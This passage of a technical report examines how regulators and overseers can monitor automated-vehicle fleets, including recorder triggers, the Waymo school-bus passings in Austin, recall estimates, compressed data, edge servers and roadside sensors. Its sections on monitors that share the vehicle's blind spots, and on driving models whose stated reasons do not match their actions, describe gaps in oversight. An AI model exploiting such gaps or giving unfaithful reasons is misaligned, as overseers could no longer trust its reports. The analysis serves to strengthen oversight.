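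GlobalAutoRegs lists the same window for two parallel UN drafts, one a regulation under which countries recognise one another's approvals and the other a global technical regulation. It lists the first as adopted in June, as UN Regulation 185. That version includes further changes to the data recording specifications, so anyone designing a recorder would need to take the final figures from the consolidated text. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

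### Why heavy vehicles need different triggers

In May 2026, OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations for vehicle manufacturers and their suppliers, objected to the triggers that the UN drafts take from the rule for heavy-vehicle crash recorders. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argued that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for a recorder that must store detailed data over several months. They also consider sudden deceleration, the activation of safety systems and the vehicle's last stop to be unreliable signs of a crash. They would rely on collision detection, with an optional airbag trigger or a new independent one.

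The United States had already criticised the last-stop trigger when the heavy-vehicle rule was drafted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for new regulation for Approval of Event Data Recorders* records the US complaint that European members had ignored repeated warnings about the trigger's technical deficiencies.

Simple mechanics supports the associations' point about crashes. If a 36-tonne truck moving at 20 metres per second hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car, the truck loses only 0.8 metres per second. It loses far more speed in an ordinary hard stop, so any threshold for lost speed low enough to detect the crash would also detect the stop. A deceleration threshold too high for braking to trigger can miss the crash. A working group report published by NHTSA once recommended that truck and bus recorders respond to decelerations above 2 to 4 g, or about 20 to 39 metres per second squared, which is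 well beyond what brakes can produce. If the collision lasts a tenth of a second, the truck's average deceleration is only about 8 metres per second squared.

But the objection is weaker for monitoring a fleet. A small crash recorder that fills up with braking events may overwrite the one crash that matters, but an operator that empties its vehicles' storage every night does not have that problem. Each false alarm produces a 250-megabyte compressed clip and takes perhaps half a minute of a reviewer's time. Replacing braking triggers with collision detection would also discard the near misses.

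The lack of a common threshold also makes it hard to compare event counts between manufacturers. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission explains that the heavy-vehicle rule has no representative threshold for a change in speed, and that manufacturers could set their own but need not. If one truck maker chooses a sensitive trigger and another a strict one, the first will record more events even if its trucks drive equally well. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a November 2025 Commission proposal for a trigger based on time to collision. This trigger would compare the vehicle with its surroundings instead of relying on braking, but the ADS would still need to detect the other object.

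### The school buses in Austin

In September 2025, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* reports that the federal regulator opened an evaluation the following month, after a media report about the incident.

More cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses were emerging in Austin, Texas, and many of the publicly available details come from cameras on the buses. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus in one case had several external cameras, including some on its stop arms, the folding signs used to stop traffic. The stop-arm cameras photograph vehicles that fail to stop. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026)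 reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall in December.

The school district's police wanted Waymo to stop operating. Assistant chief Travis Pickford said in early December that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and had refused, according to School Bus Fleet. On 10 December, Waymo informed NHTSA of a recall to update software in 3,067 vehicles, but the passings continued. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* describes several unsuccessful attempts to correct the problem.

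NTSB describes one of the later cases, from 12 January 2026, in its preliminary account of investigation HWY26FH007. Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, on a street with two lanes in each direction and a 35 mph limit. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them without an ADS as far as the account indicates, and there was no crash.

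The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant an outdated picture. The assistant was not at one of Waymo's centres abroad, where latency is higher. The stop arms were still out when the car moved, so even a picture a few seconds old would probably have shown them. A misreading of the scene seems more likely than a network delay, but NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

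A braking trigger would probably not have saved a recording of this failure, because the car broke the law by starting smoothly from a standstill. It may have braked firmly when it first stopped, but stopping was correct, and NTSB has published no deceleration figures. If a car drives past a bus without slowing down, there is even less for a braking trigger to detect.

The help request did leave a record, but anyone checking the log would have seen what looked like a routine question with a prompt answer. A better rule would be to save the clip whenever an assistant tells the ADS that a suspected hazard is absent, and to have a second person review a share of those clips. This would not catch the times the vehicle passed without the ADS asking for help.

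A fleet search could have covered those as well. Suppose each vehicle in the reference fleet passes a school bus stop at a scheduled time twice a day. Saving 20 seconds each time would produce 2,000 clips a day, or about 11 hours of footage, less than the daily random audit. The clips would also show how often cars stop correctly. The bus cameras photograph only the failures, so the 19 passings could be out of 100 encounters or 10,000.

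NTSB is also investigating a Waymo vehicle's passing of a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until then, the school district's cameras are one of the few ways for outsiders to tell whether a software change has worked.

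### Estimating how many events the triggers miss

An overseer can measure a trigger's recall by also reviewing driving that did not set it off. Suppose reviewers confirm 40 events of some kind in the triggered clips. They then check a random 1% of all the remaining driving and find 3 more. Each of those represents about 100 events, so the triggers missed about 300:

recall = 40 / (40 + 3/0.01) = 40/340 ≈ 12%.

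Three is a small number, and the true figure could be quite different. A count of 3 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an expected count anywhere from 0.62 to 8.8. The triggers may therefore have missed between 62 and about 880 events, which puts recall between 4% and 39%. A larger sample narrows the range:

| Share of remaining driving reviewed | Events found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
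|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 12% | 4% to 39% |
| 5% | 15 | 12% | 7% to 19% |
| 10% | 30 | 12% | 9% to 17% |

The range is wide, but it still rules out the possibility that the triggers catch most of the events. If the 1% sample contained no missed events, the triggers could still have missed about 300 overall, by the rule of three.

The reviewers must apply the same definition to both sets of clips, preferably without knowing which ones came from a trigger. If they know, they are likely to look harder at the triggered clips, which would make recall seem better than it is. The estimate also applies to only one kind of event, since a braking trigger might catch most near misses with other cars but almost no cases of illegally passing a school bus.

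One percent of the reference fleet's driving is 120 hours of footage a day, ten times as much as in the routine audit. An overseer could review footage at this rate for a few days after a change to a trigger or to the driving software, or only where and when the event can happen. For school buses, that means roads near bus stops on school mornings and afternoons.

Outside records allow an easier check that requires no new footage. An overseer could give the operator the times and places of the 19 passings in Austin and ask which of them its triggers had saved before anyone complained. If the triggers had saved 2, the estimated recall would be 11%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 33%. This estimate assumes that the passings Texas officials recorded are typical of all passings.

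Recall also has to be weighed against precision. If the 40 events came from 2,000 triggered clips, reviewers discarded 98% of what they watched, and the operator might raise the threshold to save them time. A higher share of the remaining clips would then contain real events, but more events would be missed, and the overseer would not see that increase. An overseer should therefore ask for a new recall estimate whenever a threshold changes, because a drop in reported events may come entirely from the change to the trigger.

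## Sending summaries made on the vehicle

A summary covers the whole trip with very little data, whereas a trigger saves a lot of data about a few moments. Summaries can therefore also reveal slow changes, such as a fleet leaving cyclists slightly less room after each software update. But the vehicle has to compute the summary itself, usually from the same perception system it drives with, and the summary then omits anything that system missed.

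### Sizes and omissions

The object list is a good example of how much data a summary saves. An identifier, type, position, size, heading, speed and confidence score for one object fit in about 50 bytes. If a vehicle lists 100 objects ten times a second, it sends

100 × 50 × 8 × 10 = 400,000 bits per second,

or 0.4 Mbps. This is a 20,000th of the reference vehicle's raw data and half a percent of its uplink. It would just fit through the crowded stadium channel. A full day of lists takes up 2.2 GB.

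| Summary | Data rate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counters and health codes | 80 bits per second | The whole scene |
| Written description | 800 bits per second | Exact positions, and anything the text does not mention |
| Planned path, with a reason | 0.05 Mbps | Most of the surroundings |
| Object list | 0.4 Mbps | Appearance, and anything undetected |
| Scene graph | 0.6 Mbps | The same, plus relations that nobody defined |
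| Learned features, six cameras | 2.5 Mbps | Detail that did not matter in training |
| Compressed video and lidar | 100 Mbps | Fine detail, especially of small objects |

A scene graph adds relations to the object list, for example that a cyclist is between the taxi and the kerb. Learned features are arrays of numbers that one neural network computes from an image for another to use. The rates are rough, and the first five are based on assumed message sizes, such as a 500-byte description every five seconds. A smaller summary can contain information that a larger one lacks. For example, a written description might mention a police officer waving traffic through a red light, while most object lists have no field for gestures.

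*Low bandwidth protocol for streaming sensor data*, a 2023 US patent for self-driving trucks, describes a truck that sends summaries of its vehicle signals, diagnostics and tracked objects in separate messages, so a remote display still works if one type fails to arrive. The truck replaces long diagnostic texts with whole numbers and sends the key to those numbers separately, for example every five minutes. An overseer who receives an archive of these messages also needs every version of the key to read the diagnostics. The truck splits large messages into pieces of, say, 2 kilobytes. A 5,000-byte object list would need three pieces. If the network lost 5% of pieces at random and the truck did not resend them, about 14% of these lists would arrive incomplete.

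### An undetected pedestrian and an empty road

Suppose the reference fleet drives over 100,000 pedestrian crossings a day, and someone is on the crossing 1,000 times. If the ADS fails to detect 2% of these people, the object lists show an empty crossing 99,020 times. The crossing was empty in 99,000 of those cases and had a pedestrian on it in the other 20. The lists look the same in both cases, and the planned path and control commands don't help either, because the vehicle drove as if the road were clear. This problem is shared blindness, in which a monitor that relies on the ADS's perception misses whatever the ADS misses.

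Information theory describes the limit more generally. Let X be what is on the road, Y the raw sensor data and Z a summary that the vehicle computes from Y alone. The data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, processing the sensor data cannot add information about the road that the data did not already contain, but it can lose some.

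If the raw images always show whether someone is on the crossing, they provide 0.081 bits of information per crossing, and the object list keeps 0.078 bits. On average, the list loses only about 3% of the information, but an overseer needs that 3% to find the 20 undetected pedestrians.

A summary that answers one question can also leave out what another requires. A list of types, positions and speeds is enough to calculate how closely a car followed a school bus, but it doesn't show whether the bus had its stop arm out, which became the important question in Austin. The operator could add a field for stop arms, but only later trips would have it. Someone could check earlier trips if the vehicle still had the images.

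The inequality applies only to information that comes through Y. A camera on the school bus or at the roadside provides separate evidence about X. If the vehicle has not overwritten the raw data, a better model can also find the missed pedestrian there.

### What survives compression

Compressed video and lidar normally don't depend on what the ADS detected, so they are more useful for finding its mistakes. How much they reveal depends on the compression method as well as the file size. Bragato, Neri and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperated Driving*, compressed lidar scans of simulated streets with two methods, G-PCC and Draco, and ran three detection models on the results. The table gives the average precision of one model, PV-RCNN. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections.

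| Scan | Size | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,066 KB | 93.5 | 60.2 | 26.2 |
| Draco, light compression | 37.6 KB | 93.4 | 56.9 | 25.3 |
| G-PCC, light compression | 33.4 KB | 93.5 | 57.7 | 26.0 |
| Draco, heavy compression | 9.4 KB | 53.7 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| G-PCC, heavier compression | 5.0 KB | 91.8 | 48.5 | 24.8 |

At ten scans a second, the 5-kilobyte version needs 0.4 Mbps, the same as the object list, and it keeps 81% of the pedestrian score. Draco's heavily compressed scans are nearly twice as large, but the model detected almost no pedestrians in them. An overseer should ask for detection scores for each type of road user, since this loss wouldn't show in the file size or the score for cars.

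G-PCC is slow: compressing and decompressing one of the 5-kilobyte scans took about 160 milliseconds, compared with 11 for Draco's heavy setting. That rules it out for remote driving, where the whole process should take less than 100 milliseconds, but an overseer who reviews the scans the next day can use it as long as the vehicle's computer keeps up with the sensor. Bragato and colleagues trained their detection models only on uncompressed scans, and retraining them on compressed ones would probably recover some of the loss.

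*RENO* (2025) presents a neural network that compresses lidar data in real time. On scans of real streets, a detection model scored 65.6 with the compressed data and 66.0 with the originals. A survey, *Point Cloud Compression and Objective Quality Assessment* (2025), cites a method that shrinks lidar data 40 to 90 times by using the similarity between successive scans. That would reduce the 277 Mbps lidar stream in Minneapolis to between 3 and 7 Mbps, though the survey describes speed as the main obstacle for advanced methods.

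Fezeu and colleagues reduced a video stream from 88 to 4.9 Mbps by switching from MJPEG, which compresses each frame separately, to the modern H.265 format. In their streaming tests, H.265 scored better than MJPEG on a standard measure of visual similarity, but a detection model found fewer objects in the H.265 video. A good picture-quality score therefore doesn't guarantee that small objects are still detectable.

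Sending both video and lidar helps because compression affects them differently, as Zhang and colleagues found with traffic cones. Fezeu and colleagues combined H.265 video with lidar thinned to half-metre cubes. The two together needed 66 Mbps, a quarter less than the MJPEG video alone.

Learned compression can make images far smaller. *DinoLink* (2026) describes features that take up 0.021 bits per pixel, compared with 0.45 for WebP, a common image format. At that rate, a camera with 1,920 by 1,040 pixels and ten frames a second would need 0.42 Mbps. A detection model scored 32.8 with these features. That score is not evidence that a remote viewer could use the result, because the method keeps what a detection model needs rather than what makes a picture look right to a person. Software that turns such features back into pictures may fill gaps with plausible detail from its training, so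 an operator would have to test how often people overlook or misjudge things in the reconstructed pictures.

When perception software controls the compression, the overseer can again miss the same objects the vehicle misses. In the method Bullo and colleagues studied, a neural network labels every lidar point before transmission. One setting deletes points labeled as road or background, and a stronger one also deletes those labeled as buildings, vegetation or traffic signs. If the network labels a pedestrian beside a hedge as vegetation, the stronger setting removes the pedestrian from the scan.

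*OASIS* (2026) proposes adjusting video compression according to how confident a detection model is in its results. In a test on everyday photographs, confidence had a correlation of 0.998 with precision, the share of reported objects that were real. But an object the model misses has no confidence score. If compression blurs a distant cyclist until the model no longer detects them, confidence in the cars it still detects can stay high, so nothing prompts the system to send a better picture.

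### Descriptions and stated reasons

A vision-language model takes in images or video and produces text. A vehicle could use one to write short descriptions of its driving, which reviewers could search for words such as "school bus".

Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, tested 25 video LLMs on 1,709 dashcam clips of crashes and other unusual events. The clips lasted 7.7 seconds on average, and the researchers chose only clips in which the event was recognisable from 16 frames. When the prompt asked for a detailed description and didn't mention danger, GPT-5 described the event correctly in 31% of clips and Gemini-3-Flash in 30%. None of the seven models tuned for driving reached 12%.

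Asking directly about danger improved the results. GPT-5 then flagged 98% of the clips but explained the event correctly in only 47%. Every clip contained an unusual event, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on flagging.

In some tests, vision-language models overlook objects more often than they invent them. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three older models could list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from Boston. The best, GPT-4.5-preview, gave a fully correct list for 29% of the images. It overlooked objects 1,591 times and invented them 252 times. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) reports that another older model, Qwen2-VL, left out at least one safety-critical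 type of object in 72% of clear street images and 86% of badly blurred ones.

Text descriptions are also more reliable for some types of question than others. In *RoadscapesQA* (2026), a test on images of Indian roads, models gave false details in 51% to 62% of their descriptions of individual objects, but some had error rates of only 6% to 7% when they described the surroundings. Text may therefore be good enough to find clips of roadworks or heavy rain, but a description that mentions no pedestrian is poor evidence that there was none.

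All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A model on a vehicle has to share limited computing power, so it may be smaller than the best available. Tuning can help small models a great deal, however. In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model to sort dashcam clips into collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. Its accuracy rose from 35%, about the level of guessing, to 77%. Before this training, it had found none of the collisions. The test used only 198 clips, a third of them collisions. Collisions are far rarer in real traffic, so most of the model's collision alarms there could be false even if it rarely misclassified normal driving.

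Some driving models also write a reason before each action, but that reason may not explain the action. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested such reasons in simulation for Uber. When a pedestrian was in the vehicle's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, the text from one model, ORION, mentioned the pedestrian 25% of the time, and the text from two versions of another model, Alpamayo, did so about 75% of the time.

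The researchers then replaced the text to test whether it affected the driving. Its effect evidently didn't depend on its meaning, even though ORION's stated intentions usually matched its actions, which makes its reasons look trustworthy. Inserting a text that had previously accompanied braking reduced the distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Inserting only the word "depicts", repeated many times, reduced it by 0.85 metres.

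Alpamayo v1.5 responded to the meaning of its stated reasons. On an empty road, substituting a false statement about a car ahead made the vehicle travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. The test may exaggerate this effect, because Alpamayo was trained on real streets and the simulated images were unfamiliar. An overseer who wants to use stated reasons as evidence should ask the operator to run the same kind of replacement test on its own model.

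### Monitors that look for perception errors

A vehicle can run a monitor that reports when perception may have failed, instead of describing everything. A novelty monitor measures how much the current sensor data differ from the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. It might flag a fallen tree or a strange vehicle. It is less likely to flag the ADS's failure to detect an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street, because nothing in the scene is unfamiliar. It may also raise alarms about harmless novelties, such as a new advertisement on a bus.

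Another type of monitor runs the same model several times and flags answers that vary. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had a small model list the objects in each image five times, and a second model compared the lists. This check flagged 305 of 310 wrong answers, but also 633 of 690 correct ones, or 94% of all images. These figures need some caution because they count 690 answers as correct, while the main test found only 78 perfect lists from the same small model. Comparing the lists also can't reveal a mistake the model repeats every time, such as overlooking the same pedestrian.

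*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models as hazard monitors on 481 accident videos and 259 safe ones, from driving and three other settings. A model's first warning counted as fully correct if it came after the danger became visible but at least a second before the accident, and named the right cause. No model met this standard in more than 20% of the accident videos. Models that caught more of the dangers also tended to raise more false alarms (correlation 0.64). False alarms were a particular problem in driving, where normal traffic looks much like the moments before a crash.

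Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for reviewers when the fleet is large. The reference fleet drives 2.16 million 20-second stretches a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 21,600 clips, or 120 hours of footage. If it caught 10 of the 20 undetected pedestrians in the earlier example, reviewers would find one of them in about every 2,160 clips. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1% to match the random audit's workload of 12 hours a day. As with triggers, an operator should report missed events and false alarms together.

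### Checking summaries and what it costs

**A second model** can catch some of what the ADS misses if it fails in different situations. Suppose it misses 5% of pedestrians overall. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the ADS, it would detect 19 of the 20 people the ADS missed. But people in dark clothing at night are hard for both models to detect, so the second model might detect only 10. Using different sensors, training data and developers should reduce the overlap. The second model needs extra computing power and will raise some false alarms. It can run on an edge server or at the operator's centre, because the 5-kilobyte lidar scans are small enough to send there. Disagreements between the models can serve as triggers.

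**Physical consistency checks** take less computation. They look for objects that jump several metres between frames or vanish in clear view, and for solid things in space that the object list treats as empty. A lidar that measures 120,000 points per sweep with 64 beams takes a reading about every 0.2 degrees along each beam's sweep. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 20 metres away would produce about seven readings per beam, or roughly 80 in total if the beams are 0.4 degrees apart. If 80 points rise above the road where the list has no object, the vehicle can flag an error without identifying the obstacle. Steam, spray and overhanging branches will cause false alarms, and lidar cannot check the colour of a traffic light.

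**Occasional raw clips** let an overseer measure how often the summaries are wrong. Two random 20-second clips per vehicle per day total 40 GB and take 32 seconds to copy at the depot. Reviewers mark every pedestrian in the images without looking at the object list, then compare the two. If they mark 3,000 different pedestrians and all are on the lists, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one omission per 1,000 pedestrians, provided the misses are independent. With the 2% miss rate in the example, they would expect to find 60 omissions. The vehicle should send its object lists before the clips are selected, so that the operator cannot correct only the lists that reviewers will check. Reviewers' time is a greater burden than bandwidth, and the method requires privacy safeguards for people in the images.

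**Keeping the raw data until someone has reviewed the summary** would let reviewers follow up anything suspicious. Object lists arrive within seconds, so software can do a first review before the ring buffer overwrites the data. If a list fails a consistency check, the software can tell the vehicle to protect the recording. Human reviewers need longer, and the vehicle has room for less than a quarter of a day's raw data. It could keep raw data only for flagged periods and compressed recordings for the rest. Reviewers could still check most later suspicions, but they would have the least chance of confirming a missed cyclist or a distant pedestrian.

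## Computing at the network edge and watching from the roadside

A vehicle's computer may be too slow to run the larger model that could check its perception. An edge server, which is a computer close to the vehicle in the network (for example at a base station, at the roadside or in a nearby data centre), can run that model instead, but only on the data the vehicle sends. Cameras and lidar on a lamp post or another car record how the vehicle moved and what was around it, regardless of what its own sensors detected or what its operator releases.

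### What a nearby server changes

A nearby server shortens the path data take after the radio link. *Stochastic End-to-End Latency Modeling of the IoT-Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) cites measurements from the European 5G-MOBIX project, where delays were 7.8 to 20 milliseconds with servers beside the base stations and 54 to 150 milliseconds with distant data centres.

Moving computing to the network edge does not shorten the delay on the radio link. In *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale*, Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2024) modelled several remotely driven vehicles sharing a 5G cell on a highway. Moving the server from the internet into the mobile company's core network cut the 99th-percentile packet delay by about 20 milliseconds. Moving it on to the base station cut only one more millisecond, because the radio link already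 accounted for over 93% of the uplink delay.

Twenty milliseconds can matter a great deal for remote driving. In one modelled case, handling the video took 80 of the 100 milliseconds allowed, leaving 20 for everything else. With the server in the core network, 98% of packets met the deadline, compared with 22% when it was on the internet. Saving 20 milliseconds makes little difference to a remote assistant who needs five seconds to answer, and none to an overseer who reviews the data the next day.

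The time saved also lets a cell serve the same vehicles with less radio spectrum. With four remotely driven vehicles per square kilometre and 60 milliseconds of video handling, delivering 99% of packets by the deadline took 40 megahertz of spectrum when the server was in the core network and 60 megahertz when it was on the internet. Even with a nearby server, uplink capacity limits how many vehicles can send large amounts of data. Parsa and colleagues estimate that 5G in New York could support a fleet equal to about 2% of the city's registered vehicles if each sent compressed sensor data, or about 9% if each sent learned features. Both figures assume that 45% of the fleet is on the road at any moment.

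### How a deadline sets the bandwidth

TURBO, a system built by Schafhalter and colleagues, sends camera images to a server that runs larger detection models than the vehicle can. The answer is useful only if the computing time C, the network round trip R and the time to upload the input all fit within the deadline D. If the input has size S, the minimum bandwidth is

b = S / (D − C − R).

Suppose a vehicle has to upload an 8-megabit input and receive the answer within 300 milliseconds. If computing takes 60 milliseconds and the round trip takes 40, that leaves 200 milliseconds for the upload, so the vehicle needs 8/0.2 = 40 Mbps. At 39 Mbps the answer arrives too late to use. A faster connection, such as 80 Mbps, delivers the answer sooner but doesn't make it more accurate.

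| Case | Time left for the upload | Minimum bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 200 ms | 40 Mbps |
| Server 20 ms closer | 220 ms | 36 Mbps |
| Round trip of 140 ms | 100 ms | 80 Mbps |
| Deadline of 150 ms | 50 ms | 160 Mbps |
| Deadline of 10 seconds | 9.9 s | 0.8 Mbps |

The last row is closest to an overseer's needs, because an overseer checking whether the vehicle missed a pedestrian can wait ten seconds for the answer, or until the vehicle is back at the depot.

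TURBO's deadlines are 150 milliseconds for detecting objects and 250 for forecasting their movement. Its largest detection model takes about 2.4 seconds on the vehicle's chip and 0.12 seconds on a data-centre processor. A 20-millisecond round trip would leave only 14 milliseconds to upload a 59-megabit camera image, which would require more than 4 Gbps. TURBO therefore compresses the images, choosing a model and a level of compression for each camera. A smaller model always runs on the vehicle, which uses that model's result if the server's result is late.

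In simulations based on Waymo's public recordings, TURBO raised average accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over the onboard models alone. The gain was up to 10 points with 150 Mbps of bandwidth and a 20-millisecond round trip, but even 150 Mbps is almost twice the reference fleet's uplink.

The researchers also drove a car with three cameras for two hours while TURBO processed the images using a server 600 miles away. TURBO did not control the car. The bandwidth mostly ranged from 0.8 to 56 Mbps, which they suspect was partly due to their antenna. During a good five-minute stretch, 88% of requests succeeded and average accuracy rose by 4.1 points.

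In that stretch, the left camera used a better model 86% of the time and the front camera 76%, but the right camera never did. TURBO gives priority to the cameras that would gain the most accuracy, and the right camera sees fewer cars where traffic drives on the right. But the right camera also faces the kerb, where a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van. The designers can give more weight to a particular camera, so an overseer should ask how they set the weights and how often each camera gets the better model.

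Schafhalter and colleagues estimate that the network and the rented processor cost $5.27 an hour, though they expect computing to be cheaper at scale. That rate comes to about $63,000 a day for the reference fleet. Running the largest model on only the 12 hours of footage in the daily random audit, with five cameras at ten frames a second, would take about 70 processor-hours and cost roughly $170 a day.

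The operator can also log disagreements between the server's model and the onboard one as triggers. These disagreements come only from places with a good connection and from the cameras TURBO favours, so they don't show how often the models disagree across the whole fleet.

### When the vehicle sends only part of the scene

*Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Zhang, Gurumadaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARDED, which splits a detection model between the vehicle and an edge server. The vehicle runs the first part on its camera and lidar data and sends the resulting features to the server, which completes the detection and marks the objects on a remote driver's video. When the uplink slows, the vehicle sends features from a narrower band of distances.

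The researchers tested this on a public driving dataset, replaying network speeds from more than 30 hours of 5G measurements. Sending the sensor data took 3,447 milliseconds, compared with 392 for all the features and 171 for a narrower band. The detection score fell slightly, from 58.9 with the sensor data to 58.0 with all the features and 57.0 with the narrower band. An overseer should ask whether such a score counts objects outside the band, since the server cannot detect them.

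Data from distant regions is important for judging how early the ADS noticed something, even if a remote driver can manage without it. Suppose a vehicle normally sends features for everything within 80 metres but cuts this to 30 metres on a slow connection, which leaves only 14% of the original area. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and the ADS first lists a pedestrian at 20 metres who was in clear view from 40, the full record shows that the ADS was two seconds late. The shortened record shows a delay of only one second.

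The band can also leave out nearby objects. SHARDED's 171-millisecond figure is for a band from 30 to 50 metres, which would exclude a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The vehicle should send the band's limits with every frame, which takes only a few bytes, so that an overseer can tell an empty area from one the vehicle didn't send. The band is likely to be narrowest in crowded places, where the network is slow and more people could be left out.

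SHARDED's positions are approximate too. Camera and lidar features can arrive at different times, so the server corrects for the distance the vehicle travelled in between. This reduced the typical error in distance from 1.5–2 metres to 0.9–1.3 metres. The correction uses only the vehicle's own speed, so it doesn't account for a cyclist who moved during the delay.

### Who controls the edge server

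If the fleet operator runs the edge server, an outside overseer gains no independence, because the operator still decides which results to pass on. In the designs that Lucas-Estañ and colleagues studied, the server is in the mobile network company's part of the system. That company is a separate business, but the fleet operator would be its customer. Parsa and colleagues recommend shared investment in edge servers, which could give a public body a say in how they are run if the contract provides for it.

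A regulator could also run a server itself, which would let it choose the detection model and keep a copy of the data that the operator couldn't later delete. But the vehicle's software would still determine which cameras, distances and moments to send, and any features it sends can already omit a pedestrian, as the summaries in the previous section can. To check what the vehicle left out, the regulator needs a sensor that the operator doesn't control.

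### Sensors at the roadside

The Streetsblog USA opinion article *We Must Price and Manage The Curb* (2026) argues that American cities can see little of what robotaxis do. States usually regulate the vehicles, so most cities can't demand the detailed operating data they get from scooter companies. Cities can still put sensors on their own poles.

Shang and Li (2026), in *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections*, tested roadside monitoring with one lidar at a junction in New York. The lidar recorded all traffic, not just automated vehicles. They labelled 8,000 sweeps, about 13 minutes of traffic, and trained a detection model on them. The model's average precision was 90 for cars, 60 for pedestrians and 55 for trucks.

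Following the same road user over time was harder. Over the first 3 minutes and 20 seconds, the system found 99% of the labelled objects, and 69% of its detections were correct. Over a period twice as long, the figures fell to 87% and 57%. People reviewed 26 possible near misses and confirmed only one. In a close encounter between a truck and a bicycle, the system estimated a time to collision of 0.55 seconds, close to the 0.62 seconds from human labels. But it estimated the smallest gap at 0.2 metres instead of 0.8, so it would be poor at measuring how much room a robotaxi gives a cyclist.

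Accuracy can be much better in simple conditions. Kumar, Kant and Pal (2023), in *Non-Intrusive Driver Behavior Characterization From Road-Side Cameras*, programmed robot cars to drive in different ways and classified their behaviour from outside video. The results were within 1% to 2% of those from the cars' own data, and most of the remaining errors came from identifying and tracking the cars. Identifying and tracking vehicles is harder at real junctions. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, still lists the effect of roadside sensing on the reliability of near-miss measurements as a less developed question.

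Fixed sensors also cover only a few places and movements. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) uses recordings from 12 overhead cameras at four junctions in Washington, D.C. The recordings contain 28 tracks of automated vehicles, half of them incomplete, and all 28 show left turns.

Larger networks are coming, mainly to control traffic signals. 110km.ru's *Как работают умные светофоры с 3D-лидарами в Нэшвилле* (2026), an article on a Russian motoring site, reports that Nashville has approved lidar equipment from the American company Ouster for another 100 junctions, bringing the total to more than 200. Each unit detects movement up to about 150 metres away. According to the article, a conventional signal upgrade costs $30,000 to $40,000 per junction, and Ouster claims its system is competitive on price. At that price, 200 junctions would cost $6 million to $8 million, before maintenance and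 staff.

Suppose the reference fleet works in a city with 4,000 kilometres of streets and 200 such junctions. If each unit covers 150 metres of four streets, the network covers 120 kilometres, or 3% of the streets. If the fleet spends its time evenly across the city, the sensors observe 360 vehicle-hours a day, 30 times as much as the random audit. But they always observe the same 3%, and the operator can find out where the sensors are. An overseer could move some portable sensors between randomly chosen streets to make the sample more representative.

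Nashville's sensors can't read number plates, according to Ouster. This protects privacy, but the city can't use plates to tell which tracks belong to robotaxis. It could instead match the tracks to time-stamped positions from the operator. The city could then detect a false position, because the sensors would show no vehicle there.

### Checking an operator's published data from the air

An outside recording can also test data that an operator has published. For *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) filmed driverless robotaxis in and around Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023. They compared the cars' movements with Waymo's public dataset of 20-second clips. They also checked the video against 40 fixed points on the road and estimated that distances travelled had a standard error of about 1.1 metres along the road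 and 0.5 metres across it.

When a traffic light turned green, the robotaxis in Phoenix followed the human-driven car ahead by about two seconds, a shorter gap than any of the 169 comparable ones in the public dataset. Of 38 stops behind another car, 5 were very unlike those in the dataset. The dataset contained too few short gaps and abrupt decelerations to represent what the researchers filmed.

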